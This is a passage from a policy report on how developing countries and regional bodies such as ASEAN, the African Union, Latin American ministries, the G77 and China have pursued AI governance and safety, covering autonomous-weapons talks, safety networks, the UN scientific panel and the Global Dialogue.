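| 2023 | 164 | 152 | A UN report on countries' views |
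| 2024 | 161 | 166 | Talks in New York open to all countries |
| 2025 | 156 | 164 | A request to finish draft elements "with a view to future negotiations" |

The committee figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) and the campaign's later reports. The regional declarations probably didn't win many extra votes, since support was already very high in 2023, before the Freetown meeting. They may have had more effect on the content of the resolutions, which moved from collecting opinions towards negotiations. But none of the three resolutions launched talks on the binding treaty that all three regions wanted.

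Some important votes also went against the campaign. The United States supported the resolution in 2023 but opposed it in December 2025, along with Russia, Israel, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China abstained both times. Argentina, a leading advocate of a treaty until Javier Milei became president, also abstained. India's position improved for the campaign, as it voted against the resolution in 2023 but neither opposed it nor abstained in 2025.

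### The night "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Developing countries did much of the preparation for the CCW's review conference in November 2026. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from a draft by the Dutch chair, and a year later more than 70 backed that draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). All 128 parties then agreed on a version of the text. In October, Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in formally proposing 25 days of negotiations in 2027 (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, drafted a mandate with a later deadline of 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for that year's General Assembly resolution.

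The conference lost its first day after Russia blocked the agenda. Russia had been expected to object to letting the EU and other observers speak. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate then changed. Its publisher campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies reported the same outcome.

| When | What governments would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
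| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, an instrument or several instruments |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

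Governments adopted the weakest version. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that experts will meet in 2027 and 2028, and that the parties will decide only afterward whether the result should be binding. Any party can block it again. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Campaigners counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that "diplomats are very slow" (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026).

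The Swiss president of the conference called the mandate a significant step forward. It commits governments to work on a text, which they had avoided for more than a decade. But it places no limit on any weapon, and armies can keep developing autonomous weapons while the experts meet.

### Conditions for success

People who study such coalitions tend to attribute their success to some mix of a precise demand, leverage, technical support, a forum where the number of countries on a side matters, and division among the powerful. The table applies these factors to the cases here and the earlier ones on medicines and crops, though several entries are judgement calls.

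| Case | Precise demand | Leverage | Technical support | Numbers count | Powerful divided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified crops, 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Binding treaty |
| Medicines, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Wording that governments used |
| Domain names, 2005 | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | A discussion forum |
| Telecommunications, 2012 | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Treaty without the West |
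| COVID-19 waiver, 2022 | No | Little | Yes | No | Partly | Narrow and unused |
| Cybercrime, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treaty not yet in force |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | Yes | Little | Yes | No | Partly | More talks |

A precise demand makes it easier for hesitant governments to agree, because they can see what it will require of them. This helped the medicines coalition at Doha, while the sweeping COVID-19 waiver proposal did worse. But the proposal on autonomous weapons specified even the number of days, and it failed. Its precision helped its opponents, since Russia could defeat it by objecting to a few words. The cybercrime coalition got a treaty despite starting with a sprawling draft.

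Leverage best explains the results. Countries that buy seed can refuse it, and police forces everywhere need help from other countries. Nobody could make the United States share the root zone file or make Russia limit its drones. But in 2014 the United States announced that it would give up its oversight, even though Brazil had no practical leverage over it. A scandal can apparently replace leverage when the concession matters little to the country making it. The scandal did not get Brazil strong language on surveillance, which the United States cared about much more.

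Technical support seems necessary for a good text but does little to overcome a determined opponent. Médecins Sans Frontières helped developing countries prepare for Doha. The campaign on autonomous weapons has had the support of the Red Cross, lawyers and computer scientists for more than ten years, but Russia was still able to obstruct the talks by waiting until 3:30 in the morning. The cybercrime treaty was adopted although many independent experts opposed it. Officials from the UN's crime office helped the negotiators, so a coalition can manage with a secretariat's support instead.

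In a forum that decides by majority vote, a coalition can start a process that powerful states would rather avoid. The best example is the 79 to 60 vote on the cybercrime treaty, after which Western governments that had opposed the treaty spent years helping to write it. But opponents can also ignore the result, as they did with the treaty that the majority won in Dubai in 2012. The nuclear ban treaty is an even starker example. Developing countries and a few European allies adopted it by vote in 2017, and by October 2025 it had 74 parties, none of which had nuclear weapons. The two clearest successes, on crops and medicines, came in bodies that work by consensus. Opponents could have blocked them, but would have lost trade or attracted bad publicity.

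Campaigners on autonomous weapons could now move negotiations to the UN General Assembly, where neither Russia nor the United States has a veto, and they would probably get a treaty. Those two countries would almost certainly not join. The treaty might still influence what other armies buy, as the 1997 ban on landmines did, but it would not cover some of the countries furthest ahead in developing these weapons.

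A split among powerful countries helps a coalition much less when the one that changes sides doesn't control the technology. The EU's support was valuable on genetically modified crops because European shoppers were a large part of the market. In 2005 the EU moved towards the developing countries' position on who should control internet domain names, but the United States kept control. Austria, Belgium and Ireland co-sponsored the 2026 proposal on autonomous weapons, but Russia and the United States both opposed it. European support would help a coalition on frontier AI win rules on what companies may sell in Europe, but the coalition would need the United States or China on its side to limit how companies train or test their strongest models.

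## What regional bodies in Asia, Africa and Latin America have done on AI safety

The coalitions on drug patents and autonomous weapons formed around particular negotiations. Regional organisations such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the African Union (AU) are more permanent. They have secretariats and meet every year whatever is on the agenda, so they could fund safety work as well as call for it. So far they have published a lot about AI but done little testing.

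### The ASEAN guides

In Singapore in February 2024, ASEAN's digital ministers released a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics. It is for organisations that design or use "traditional" AI in commercial, non-military work, according to VOV World, a Vietnamese state broadcaster. Traditional AI means systems that sort, score or predict, rather than chatbots and image generators. The guide has seven principles, including fairness and security, and a method for deciding how closely people should supervise a system. A bank might let software approve small loans on its own but have an employee review every rejection. Much of this method came from a framework Singapore published for its own companies in 2019.

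A second guide, on generative AI, followed in January 2025. It covers false answers, deepfakes and leaks of confidential data, and recommends testing, incident reporting and research on alignment. Ministries and companies can use both guides as written. But the guides are voluntary, so nobody has to report compliance, and neither limits the capabilities of frontier models.

Vietnam's binding AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, the first comprehensive one in Southeast Asia. *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026) groups it with laws that follow an approach pioneered by the European Union, which sorts AI systems by the harm they can do and puts stricter requirements on the riskier ones. An industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google had asked the government for an 18-month delay. The law went ahead on time but gives existing systems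 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance.

### A safety network that was slow to open

In October 2025 ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on an AI Safety Network, published after their summit in Kuala Lumpur (ASEAN, 2025). Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, had proposed the network. It is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help governments develop safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The network is voluntary and non-binding. The risks the leaders named include misinformation, fraud and cross-border harms, so they were using "safety" in the broad sense.

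ASEAN's secretary-general went further in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (Kao, 2026), telling an audience in Shanghai that governments agreed AI "must not surpass or replace humans". This is close to a concern about losing control of AI, but none of the network's listed tasks would help detect or prevent such a loss.

Malaysia will host the ASEAN AI Safety Network's secretariat in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). Under the plan described in the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025), a Governing Council of senior officials will set the network's direction. ASEAN's leaders left the funding to their digital ministers. In their January 2026 joint statement, the ministers pledged to "operationalise the Network" but gave no budget or number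 of staff (ASEAN, 2026).

The opening of the ASEAN AI Safety Network has been delayed. In August 2025, Kao looked forward to its formal establishment "by early 2026" (*Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, 2025). Malaysia's digital minister gave a similar date for the headquarters that October, according to The Star's *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL* (2025). In July 2026, Kao was still promising the opening "within this year". It is unclear whether ASEAN met that deadline, and there is no sign of a joint test or published method from the network by early December.

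One likely reason is that ASEAN's chair changes every year and each chair brings its own projects. Malaysia made the network one of its "Priority Economic Deliverables" for 2025, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (MyDIGITAL, 2025). The Philippines took over in 2026 and concentrated on helping small businesses use AI. The economic section of that year's May summit statement (ASEAN, 2026) discusses a proposed AI hub for these businesses at some length but doesn't mention the safety network. Singapore, the next chair, plans to push for wider use of AI and easier data flows across borders, according to *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption* (Baharudin, 2026). If it also made safety a priority, it could give the network experienced testers.

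Another problem is that the network overlaps with ASEAN's existing Working Group on AI Governance. In January the ministers put the working group in charge of the region's collective safety efforts and gave the network a supporting role (summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Hanoi Digital Declaration (6th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting) including Artificial Intelligence commitments*). The network would add most by doing something the working group doesn't, such as testing popular chatbots in Malay, Thai and Vietnamese.

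All ASEAN members can now use a computing facility that their leaders welcomed at the May summit. It has 4.2 petaflops of GPU power, or 4.2 quadrillion calculations a second. Going by Nvidia's published speeds, that equals between four and about 125 of its H100 chips, depending on the precision of the calculations. Even four would be enough to run and test a fairly large open model, but 125 would be too few to train a frontier model.

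### What the consensus rule explains

ASEAN's charter bases decisions on consultation and consensus, so any of the 11 members can hold up an agreement. Singapore has led AI tests with Britain and Japan, while Laos and Timor-Leste have few AI specialists of any kind. A rule that every government must test chatbots before its ministries use them would be easy for Singapore and very hard for Timor-Leste. Members therefore tend to agree on advice. One ASEAN project collected industry's views on AI and turned them into "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks", from which each government can choose what suits it.

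But consensus doesn't rule out binding commitments. On 14 November 2026 ministers signed the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which is expected to enter into force early in 2027 (Xinhua, *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines*, 2026). It is legally binding and covers electronic payments, data flows and online trade, while on AI it provides for cooperation. Members apparently accept obligations when they expect to sell more, and they may not yet see a comparable gain from safety rules. The charter also lets some members go ahead of others on economic commitments if all members agree, which could suit a testing scheme that only five or six governments are ready to join.

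Consensus doesn't fully explain the network's delay either, because the slow part came after the leaders had approved it in October 2025 and the ministers had endorsed it in January. ASEAN has moved faster on computer security. It launched a regional emergency response team in October 2024, and by May 2025 every member was on the team's platform for sharing information about cyberattacks. That project had a narrow task, and governments could see the attacks it was meant to address. A safety network might do well to start the same way, by sharing reports of AI-assisted scams.

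### The African Union's strategy and the Africa AI Council

The AU's governments endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. It is mainly a plan for using AI in farming, health, education and public services, but it also deals with risk. The African Observatory on Responsible AI, in a 2026 submission to the UN, lists the strategy's four kinds of risk:

- environmental risks, such as the water that data centres use and the dumping of old AI hardware
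- system-level risks, such as damage to elections or greater inequality
- structural risks, including cyberattacks, bias and lost jobs
- risks to African values, for example if models learn little from African languages and displace indigenous knowledge.

In its AI strategy, the African Union planned to spend 2025 and 2026 setting up institutions, helping governments write national strategies and finding money, and to start the main projects in 2028. The strategy doesn't provide for inspectors or testers, but it gives African governments a common list of concerns, which few other regions have.

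The Africa AI Council belongs to a different organisation, Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 African governments with a permanent secretariat in Kigali. Smart Africa announced the council at a summit there in April 2025 and inaugurated it that November. The council brings ministers together with companies and civil society to agree on priorities from infrastructure to skills. At the April summit, governments also proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, to be financed by public, private and philanthropic sources. That is nearly 50 times the budget of India's AI programme and would be hard to raise.

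The African Observatory on Responsible AI presents the council as already working and asks for investment to support it. It is much more critical of African AI initiatives overall, which it says often "start from ground zero, build up, run out of funds, and collapse", after which somebody else begins again. The continent has many frameworks but no institution with a clear mandate to enforce them, so a company can operate from whichever country has the weakest rules. The Observatory consulted researchers, officials and activists from several African countries, so the criticism comes from people who want regional governance to succeed.

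Smaller groups of countries have done some of the more practical work. Benin, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea, Mali and Senegal have produced guidelines for ethical AI in French-speaking Africa, with help from the AU's development agency. Producing guidelines is easier for six governments with a common language than for the AU's 55 members, and officials in the six countries can use them without waiting for a translation.

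### An African agenda for AI safety

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for safety work on the continent. Two of its 25 authors, Abungu and Adan, had argued two years earlier that apparent bystanders could shape the outcome of advanced AI. The paper takes its three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and wider effects on society) from the International AI Safety Report, the main scientific review of the subject, and illustrates them with African examples. In one, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to a self-described youth organisation that had used the chatbot to write comments about Ghana's presidential election.

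Only 26.8% of the African Union (AU) states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The AU has 55 members, and with 55 states or fewer, only 11 out of 41 gives that percentage, so 30 of the 41 had apparently done nothing. The 14 members not measured may well have done less, since countries with little AI policy are harder to measure. A state could also count as active without having tested any AI system.

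Segun and colleagues make five proposals:

1. a policy approach that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable people first
2. an African AI Safety Institute
3. programmes to improve public understanding of AI
4. an early warning system, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages
5. a yearly AI Safety and Security Forum run by the AU.

The fourth has progressed the most, though mostly through work outside the AU. The Masakhane African Language Hub's work and the benchmarks that the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI has planned both help, but neither is an early warning system. That would require testers to run the benchmarks on each new model and someone in government to act on bad results.

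There is no sign that anyone has set up the institute. The paper found none on the continent in August 2025, and the Observatory wrote in 2026 that AI governance in Africa still lacked an "institutional home". The Observatory's survey of African initiatives doesn't include a yearly AU safety forum either. It still calls literacy "underappreciated", although various governments and charities run programmes to improve public understanding. The first proposal is a principle, so it is harder to tell whether it has been carried out, but the Observatory's request for a global convention on AI and human rights follows the same approach.

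Opinion on the institute may also have shifted. Three people who wrote the paper took part in the Observatory's consultation, which concluded that Africa would probably do better to fund and connect existing bodies than to create new ones, though it left open the possibility of a purpose-built body. An institute inside an existing organisation would cost less and open sooner, and Smart Africa's secretariat is an obvious candidate to host it. But the institute might then take on the priorities of Smart Africa, an alliance that exists to spread digital technology.

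Independence matters more here than it would for an institute that only tests foreign chatbots, because several of the paper's examples concern governments. Ugandan police said facial recognition cameras had helped them find more than 836 suspects, and activists feared the police would use the cameras against the opposition. An institute that answered to AU governments could grade chatbots in Swahili, as Kenya's testers have done, without giving ministers a reason to object, but it would find it awkward to investigate a system like Uganda's.

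### Latin America's declarations and a shared model

In October 2023 ministers and officials from about 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries met in Santiago, Chile, and signed a declaration on ethical AI. UNESCO and CAF, the region's development bank, organised the meeting with the Chilean government. The signatories agreed to set up a working group to prepare a regional intergovernmental council on AI. Ministerial meetings in Cartagena and Montevideo produced two more declarations in 2024, and the Montevideo meeting also adopted a roadmap covering regulation, jobs, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure.

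These declarations draw heavily on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, so Latin America has mostly adapted a global text. A council would give the ministers a permanent forum to coordinate their policies, but none of the declarations gives it the laboratories, testers or access to companies' models that it would need to be a safety institute.

Latin America's most concrete joint project is Latam-GPT, a language model that Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) launched in February 2026 after working with dozens of institutions across the region to collect data. It cost about $550,000, funded mainly by CENIA and CAF. The team kept the cost low by further training Meta's open model Llama 3.1 instead of building a model from scratch. They want Latam-GPT to handle Latin American history, law and everyday speech better than models from California do.

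Latam-GPT matters for safety even though it is not a safety project, because further training can weaken an open model's safeguards. Its builders therefore need to test it again after training, preferably in Portuguese and the region's Indigenous languages as well as Spanish. People who have trained such a model also know how to test one. The ten-language test estimated earlier at $189,000 would cost about a third as much as Latam-GPT did, so CAF and CENIA could afford a modest shared testing programme. The institutions that supplied data could also supply graders.

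For now, the region's best safety work is national or private, such as the Brazilian data protection authority's order to Meta and the audits by Eticas. Smaller countries depend more on outsiders. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) places Caribbean and Pacific island states in a group that relies on rule templates from UNESCO or regional organisations, because they have few specialists to write their own. A template is a sensible way for a country with 100,000 people to get an AI policy, but UNESCO or the regional organisation then decides which risks it covers.

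### 327 documents and a "third path"

Cambridge researchers Turobov, Coyle and Harding argue in *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025) that regional bodies matter more than this record suggests. Their evidence is 327 official documents on AI from four forums, published from 2015 to 2024, including leaders' statements, strategies and press releases. One of the forums is Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of Pacific Rim economies that promotes trade. The researchers used a language model to sort passages by theme, checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand, and then mapped how the themes connect.

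| Forum | Documents | US and China both members |
|---|---|---|
| APEC | 72 | Yes |
| ASEAN | 85 | No |
| African Union | 99 | No |
| G20 | 71 | Yes |

The researchers found that all four forums prioritised the same ten themes, including education, work, climate and gender equality. They also found different routes to similar goals, which they call functional equivalence. To reduce bias, for example, APEC favours testing rules on a small scale first, while the AU promises datasets that represent African cultures. The researchers conclude from this that the "global majority" is rejecting a choice between American and Chinese models and taking a third path, where governments start from practical problems and keep their different rules compatible.

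At a single meeting in January 2026, ASEAN's digital ministers welcomed or endorsed yearly work plans with China, the United States, the EU, Russia, Japan, South Korea and India. Southeast Asian governments clearly don't want to depend on one power, and they have kept all seven interested in working with them.

The broader claim is weaker. Turobov and colleagues write that this global majority represents 62% of the world's economy, but that is APEC's share, and APEC includes the United States and China. About 44% of the documents come from forums to which both belong. Agreement in those forums can't show that other countries are rejecting the two powers' models, because the two powers helped write the texts. The ten themes, which don't include safety, are also very general. Digital transformation and international cooperation would probably appear in the G7's documents too.

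Documents show what a government was willing to put in writing and when, but not whether its promises changed anything. They are useful for studying agendas, and the 99 AU texts are good evidence that African governments care about controlling their own data. In the study, commitments to fairer data also count as evidence that accountability outcomes are converging, but someone would have to audit systems in use to know whether they had become fairer. Showing influence over other people's rules requires comparing drafts, as in the comparison that shows how African wording on medicines survived at Doha.

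Cai and Guan, at Fudan University in Shanghai, are more sceptical about a common path. They expect developing countries' differences in computing power, skills and preferred rules to prevent a third pole from forming soon. They classify most AU members as putting development first, ASEAN as balancing between outside powers' rules, and India, Brazil and the Gulf states as seeking technological independence. They expect loose cooperation on specific issues, such as cheaper computing, open models and data in local languages. Their forecast fits the regional record better. The Cambridge researchers may be right that governments describe similar problems, but those governments have created few shared institutions.

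### Whether anyone outside has changed course

The *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026), issued in January, is the outside text that most clearly refers to regional work. It recognises both ASEAN guides, which gives them some standing with a G7 member. But ASEAN co-wrote the statement, and recognising a guide doesn't oblige Japan to follow it. The same limits apply to the commitment to responsible AI in disaster management that India and ASEAN made in November, reported in IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026). The World Bank's 2026 work plan with ASEAN also includes cooperation with the safety network, which could bring the network money or staff.

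There is little evidence that these regional bodies have influenced practice. No AI company appears to have changed a model or delayed a release because of an ASEAN guide, the AU strategy or the Santiago Declaration. Outside organizations have had more influence on these regions than the regions have had on them. The EU has influenced Vietnam's law, UNESCO has influenced the Latin American ministers, and Meta has influenced Latam-GPT.

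The countries with the most to offer have mostly worked outside their regional bodies. Singapore and Kenya do their joint testing through the International Network. Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety in its own national statement in September 2026 (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Working outside a regional body is quicker than persuading ten neighbours, but it leaves them with little experience of the work.

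A regional body could offer companies one test for many markets, which a single small country can't. Cai and Guan suggest that regions recognise one another's testing tools, and the same idea would work within a region. If five ASEAN governments agreed to accept a safety test of a health chatbot done in Kuala Lumpur, the developer would save the cost of four more tests, but a failure would shut it out of clinics in five countries instead of one. The governments would need a test they all trusted and would have to be willing to refuse a popular product.

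## How developing countries have acted as a bloc at the UN and with China

The G77 needs agreement among 134 governments, compared with 11 for ASEAN. G77 members range from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to countries where most people have never been online, and they include China, which builds frontier models. The group still negotiates as one bloc at the UN, and it has long been united on money, training and technology transfer. Agreeing on AI safety may be harder, since its members face different risks and buy their AI from rival suppliers.

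Two episodes give some idea of how united the bloc is. In 2025 it negotiated over the design of two new UN bodies on AI. In September 2026 each government had to decide for itself whether to sign an appeal for control of frontier models.

### What the G77 wanted from resolution 79/325

The General Assembly agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI, but it left their design to later talks run by Costa Rica and Spain. Iraq, which chaired the Group of 77 in 2025, read out the bloc's statements. Kenya negotiated on the bloc's behalf for eight months, and the group thanked Kenya when the talks ended.

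In February 2025 the Group of 77 asked for an AI panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments have a formal role above the scientists. Governments would form a plenary and elect a bureau, and independent experts would write the reports in working groups. The bloc's list of possible topics, which it said was incomplete, had five entries under opportunities, such as AI for the UN's development goals, and one under risks, "Potential risks of emerging systems".

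A month later the Group of 77 added that it "strongly" rejected a selection committee for the experts and said the panel should offer fellowships or training. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gave the bloc only part of what it wanted.

| Subject | What the G77 asked for | What resolution 79/325 says |
|---|---|---|
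| Control of the panel | A plenary of governments and a bureau they elect | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity, who elect their own co-chairs |
| Choice of experts | An open process without a selection committee | The Secretary-General recommends a list and the Assembly appoints it |
| Research | Power to commission new studies | Summaries of existing research |
| Training | Fellowships or courses | No programme of the panel's own |
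| Place of the Dialogue | A separate meeting that doesn't move each year | Up to two days beside other UN meetings, alternating between Geneva and New York |
| Result of the Dialogue | Policy recommendations and shared frameworks | A co-chairs' summary, with talks on "common understandings" from 2027 |
| Funding | Full disclosure | Existing UN resources, plus voluntary gifts that must be public |

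The bloc did better on representation. Each body must have one co-chair from a developing country and one from a developed country, and no more than two panel members may share a nationality or an employer. The Dialogue's subjects include developing countries' capacity gaps. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI is first on the list, but the resolution doesn't mention frontier models or loss of control, and it leaves out military AI.

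The planned outcome of the Dialogue became weaker with each draft. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the June 2025 draft provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The July draft replaced the resolution with a declaration, and the adopted text provides only for consultations to agree on "common understandings".

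Tony Oweke, who represented the bloc in UN talks on AI, describes the dispute over the UN's AI panel in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative link to the panel and more say in nominating experts, while rich countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep the big technology companies and the UN's own competing agencies from steering the panel. They couldn't agree on detailed working rules, so they adopted a vague text.

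Losing this argument may have been good for safety. IPCC assessments take six to seven years, and Oweke notes that governments have found it increasingly difficult to approve them. On a seven-year cycle, an assessment that began when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would appear in late 2029. The AI panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report that July. But a government can more easily ignore a report it had no part in, especially if the findings are inconvenient.

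The G77 joined the consensus in August 2025 when the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The bloc had stayed together through eight months of detailed bargaining, which is impressive for a group of its size. But it was bargaining over who appoints experts and who pays for training. No member had to accept a limit on an AI model or criticise its supplier.

### Forty experts and their first report

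The Secretary-General chose the 40 panel members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The resolution asks for geographical balance but sets no regional quotas. It allows at most two members per nationality, so the panel includes people from at least 20 countries. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Oweke points out that four of the 40 work mainly for large American technology companies, which is awkward for a panel meant to be independent of them.

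When the General Assembly considered the list of members in February 2026, the Group of 77 (G77) supported the list, praised its geographical breadth and regretted that a vote had been called. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay, a G77 member, voting against.

The panel's preliminary report covers seven areas, including the state of AI science, the economy, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). It describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to regulate AI well but may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. According to Chatham House, the report found no robust way to evaluate autonomous agents and counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, most of them voluntary and run by companies. It also covers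 sexual deepfakes and the environmental impact of data centres.

The report therefore deals with both meanings of safety. Bengio said on its release that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. This is a much stronger statement about frontier risk than any the G77 has made in its own name, and Bengio co-chairs a panel whose members the G77 endorsed. A government that wants the bloc to take frontier risk more seriously can now cite a UN source instead of a British or American institute.

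### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants in all. The co-chairs had earlier given lower figures of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Even 100 countries would be far more than took part in the Bletchley or Seoul summits.

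The preparations produced some of the best evidence on what governments want. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, academics, campaigners and engineers. ITU says governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups ranked safety first. G77 countries make up more than two-thirds of the UN's members, so the governments' ranking probably reflects the bloc's priorities. It is also consistent with the G77's statement in Geneva that AI is first a development issue. Governments that ranked capacity-building first may still consider safety important.

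The co-chairs' summary records broad agreement on narrowing the gaps between countries, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating across borders. It also says developing countries need access to AI and the capacity to develop, shape and govern it. Hardly any government would object to these points, which is probably why they appear as areas of agreement.

Costa Rica made a more specific proposal, suggesting that interested countries reach "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House explains this as shared terms, comparable categories of risk, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and methods for testing models in several languages. If a hospital chatbot in San José recommends a dangerous dose to a patient, for example, a regulator in Nairobi could use a common reporting form to find the case and check whether a clinic there uses the same model. Costa Rica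 doesn't need a frontier developer or many chips to lead on this, but a shared form is useful only if hospitals fill it in and officials read it.

The Dialogue settled very little about money. In April the Group of 77 had complained that the draft programme left out a proposed Global Fund on AI and included too little on financing in general. It had also asked what had happened to the travel support the resolution encouraged donors to provide. The resolution offers only existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, so nobody has to pay for the Dialogue or the training that most developing countries want from it. Participants in a follow-up session in Geneva were still discussing what the Global Network Initiative calls "the financing gap facing the Global South".

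The format was also a constraint. Three-minute speeches from all 163 delegations would take a little over eight hours, more than half of a two-day meeting. The G77 had asked for a longer plenary so that every delegation could speak, and for more time with the scientists. It also wanted no overlapping sessions, because many of its delegations are small. These requests are reasonable, but together they leave less time for governments to work through a difficult subject such as testing.

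The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs will lead non-binding talks on "common understandings". Chatham House thinks the process can help other countries align their rules but cannot constrain the United States or China. The process also may not last, because the Assembly can reconsider both bodies when it reviews its wider agreement on digital technology in the session that starts in September 2027.

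### China as supporter and competitor

China's place in the bloc is unusual because it normally supports the common positions, but its companies also sell AI models and equipment to other members.

China led its first General Assembly resolution on AI in July 2024. Resolution 78/311 called for international cooperation to build developing countries' AI capacity, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it. The United States supported it, and China had supported the US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that March. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. Neither is binding, so countries could support both without choosing between safety and capacity-building.

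BRICS, a smaller group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has taken a similar position. At a summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, its leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance. They wanted the UN to have the central role, defended each country's right to make its own rules, and called for developing countries to have fair access to the technology. India took over the chair in 2026. The members can easily agree that the United States shouldn't decide who gets AI, but they would find it harder to agree on inspections because China and Russia would have to accept them too.

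Twenty-nine countries, including Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos, Kazakhstan and Russia, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It will be an independent intergovernmental body with headquarters in Shanghai, and its aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing.

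China's supporters see the organisation as providing help that others have failed to give. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese state website, contrasts the organisation with Western export controls and says it gives developing countries "a genuine seat at the drafting table". The commentary cites China's promise of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, its planned AI centres for ASEAN, the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS, and its open models, which have lowered costs for developers elsewhere. The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two American models makes this case more persuasive than it would have been a year earlier.

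The other reading is that China wants to lead these countries. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) describes Beijing as "courting the Global South" with training and infrastructure as part of a bid for more influence over global governance. The training offer is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each of the other G77 members. The headquarters, the original proposal and the most advanced technology are all Chinese.

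Both readings can be true, just as Britain's Bletchley summit both helped other governments and raised Britain's standing. China and the smaller members mostly agree on cheaper access, open models and fewer export controls, but the important question for safety is what happens when their interests differ. A health ministry in Jakarta or Islamabad might want a Chinese model independently tested before using it, and the results published even if they were bad. An organisation based in Shanghai could find that difficult. The ministry would also have trouble getting an American company to accept such a test, but it would at least have rival suppliers and the British institute's published work to draw on.

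Some members may also want less regulation than China has at home. Chen quotes Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, who told the Shanghai conference that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first had to be able to seize opportunities. Argentina took a similar position at the UN, although it is aligned with the United States, so a preference for light rules evidently doesn't depend on which power a country is closer to.

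### Who signed the Call for Control

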